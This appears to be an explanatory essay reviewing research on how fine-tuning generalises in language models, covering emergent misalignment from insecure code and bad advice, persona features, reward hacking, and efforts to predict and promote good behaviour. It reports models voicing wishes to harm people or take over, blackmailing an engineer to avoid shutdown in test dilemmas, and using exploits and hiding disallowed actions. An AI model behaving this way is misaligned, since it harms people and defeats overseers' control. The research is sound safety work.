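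In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of one small part. On the usual test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A year later, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical imaging and other fields. They called the problem underspecification, meaning the training task does not determine which of many equally good models training will produce.

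The same thing happens in newer models when their earlier training differs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a developer's description of how its model should behave, then gave them fine-tuning meant to make them behave well. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description the earlier documents discussed. No one could have predicted which model would adopt which values from the fine-tuning data alone.

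*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that changed how widely a model applied what it learned. The researchers trained a model in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) while a prompt gave it a character, such as "Competitor". The behaviour stayed largely within that character, with a narrowness score of 34.6 points. In another version, the model first learned to continue ordinary web text the same way in that character as it did by default. After the same training in reward hacking, narrowness was only 2.0 points, so the model hacked almost as readily without the character as with it.

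Some differences in training matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the training schedule would let models learn bad advice without becoming harmful in general. None of the schedules made a meaningful difference.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result from fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model went on to write insecure code, as expected. But in reply to questions unrelated to programming, it also said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

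"Write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" both fit all 6,000 examples. A million more examples of the same kind would not have distinguished between them, because they would all have been about code.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have generalized something the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would hand over flawed code without a good reason.

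In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each request a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user who needed money fast asked for ideas. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the problem could be hard to catch by skimming the data.

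Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used examples in which the assistant merely has unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these also produced some misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

### How often it happens

The effect is real but less common than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

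Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code both times. Three others did so only once, so their results varied by chance even with the same data and starting model, much as with the copies of BERT.

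Other attempts to repeat the result have produced different findings about which models are at risk. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, though it did not repeat the training with different seeds. It also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

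Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model at several points during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of about 40 steps, or roughly 1,000 examples, with no significant misalignment. It became broadly misaligned later, through further training on a task it had already mostly learned. So in this case, at least, stopping after fewer examples made the model's behaviour closer to what people would expect.

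*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about stopping training early. In its experiments with bad medical and sports advice, shorter training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the advice itself. The results probably differ because medical advice is closer to the test questions than computer code is. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when they trained models on medical data.

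### Why the broad lesson wins

One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of characters during pretraining. Its training data contains a great many stories and arguments, and predicting what a malicious speaker will say next requires some representation of such a speaker. A single change that makes the model sound more like that character then accounts for all 6,000 examples. Learning to be harmful only when writing code would require both that change and an exception to it.

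Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open models and got misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

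The effect also appeared when Wang's team used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Rewards carry so little information that the model could hardly have learned a whole malicious character from them alone. It is much more plausible that the model already had the character, as with the mathematical abilities that training on one problem brought out.

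Li, Dai and colleagues reject this explanation. If every misaligned model had adopted the same villainous persona, the change inside the network should be similar whatever the training data. They compared the directions of these changes on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the changes from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

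They also rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Since the content was equally bad in both versions, this difference is evidence against the idea that the model simply becomes evil. The model could still be adopting characters, because different data could bring out different ones, and a model may respond more to a familiar sort of conversation. The evidence against a single, all-purpose evil character seems strong, but there is also strong evidence that models draw on something they already had.

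### Getting good behaviour to spread

Developers face the same problem when they try to train a model to behave well. They can show it only a limited number of situations, but they want it to behave well in the rest too.

Anthropic tested this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The rates are averages over three tests.

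| Extra training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning as well | 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining nearly the same opportunity to misbehave had a surprisingly weak effect, since the model still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before. When the examples also gave the reasons for declining, the rate fell much further.

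In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice data was much less like the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits, where training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour.

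The 64 rules suggest why. "Behave well in this sort of test" and "behave well" both fit the near-copies, but the narrower rule doesn't apply when somebody wants advice about a copyright dispute. Fewer narrow rules fit examples that come from an unfamiliar setting and include reasons. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19% instead of 1%. The team also tried many data sets and picked the best, so some of the advice data's success on these three tests may come from selection, which makes the audits better evidence.

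In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's values and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for one of the company's models, training on documents about aligned AI gave about the same results on realistic chat and agent tests as training on documents about misaligned AI. Effects on tests that more closely resembled the documents tended to vanish after training for reasoning. The two companies used different models and documents, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

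The outlook is better for failures that already have good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Even so, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey was writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, and said this work is needed partly because developers must anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

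Bad lessons do not always spread, and good behaviour can spread quickly when a model has had it before. Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models did not generalise the bad lesson consistently. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the team made the lengths similar. The model had apparently learned something unintended about length.

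### Did anyone see it coming?

Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Kutasov and colleagues expected documents about Claude's values to help, and gave reasons, but they were surprised by how little the near-copies helped and how much the advice did. Since then, several groups have tried to predict such results before training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions for *Alignment Forecasting* about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data would make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common. Forecasters could see the data but not the trained model. Leading language models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast how their own behaviour would change did worse than chance.

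A more elaborate system reached 0.80. One AI searches the data for harmful patterns, another rates how strongly they push towards each kind of misbehaviour, and a simple formula combines the ratings with how common that misbehaviour usually is. The system's mean squared error was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases turned out badly, so always predicting 22% would have given an error of 0.17. The system is useful, but most of the uncertainty remains. It predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, and filtering out the data it flagged had no clear benefit in open conversation.

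Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied how training a model for one trait affects its other traits. They fine-tuned models on just 50 examples of each of 24 traits, from cooperation to spite. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although human psychology suggested the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the actual effects. Results from the same training on other models were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.71.

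This fits the idea that people can learn a bias by observing its effects. Models with similar pretraining seem to generalise in similar ways, even when nobody can say why. But reinforcement learning had different side effects from fine-tuning on examples, so observers need to study the kind of training whose results they want to predict.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a simple pattern that carries over between models. If p is the share of unsafe answers on the training topic and q is the share on another topic, then

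Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the two topics. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to 31% of questions about home repairs. A model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions would give them to 61% of home repair questions, or about 50% if β were 0.4.

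The team fitted the line to some models and used it to predict another. The line typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One model's unsafe advice spread from sports to medicine much less than the others' did. Changing only the last three layers gave a flatter line than changing only the first three, so two models could be equally unsafe on the training topic but differ on another. The method also needs p, which nobody knows until after training.

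Li, Dai and colleagues can predict which questions a misaligned model will answer most harmfully. Before training, they used the numbers inside the original network to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the training data. Closer questions later got more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. That is a strong correlation, but it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and from the layer that worked best, so predictions about a single question would be less accurate. The method also ranks the questions without forecasting how harmful the answers will be. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to forecast a rate, and on one task it predicted 23% where the trained model reached 63%.

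Most of these methods depend on records from similar models, and they are less reliable for unusual models. Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models for their test. A language model given the results of weaker models trained on the same data did worse than their system for auditing the data. If Sutskever is right that a new principle will let future systems learn from far less data, those systems will rely more on a bias that nobody has yet been able to observe.
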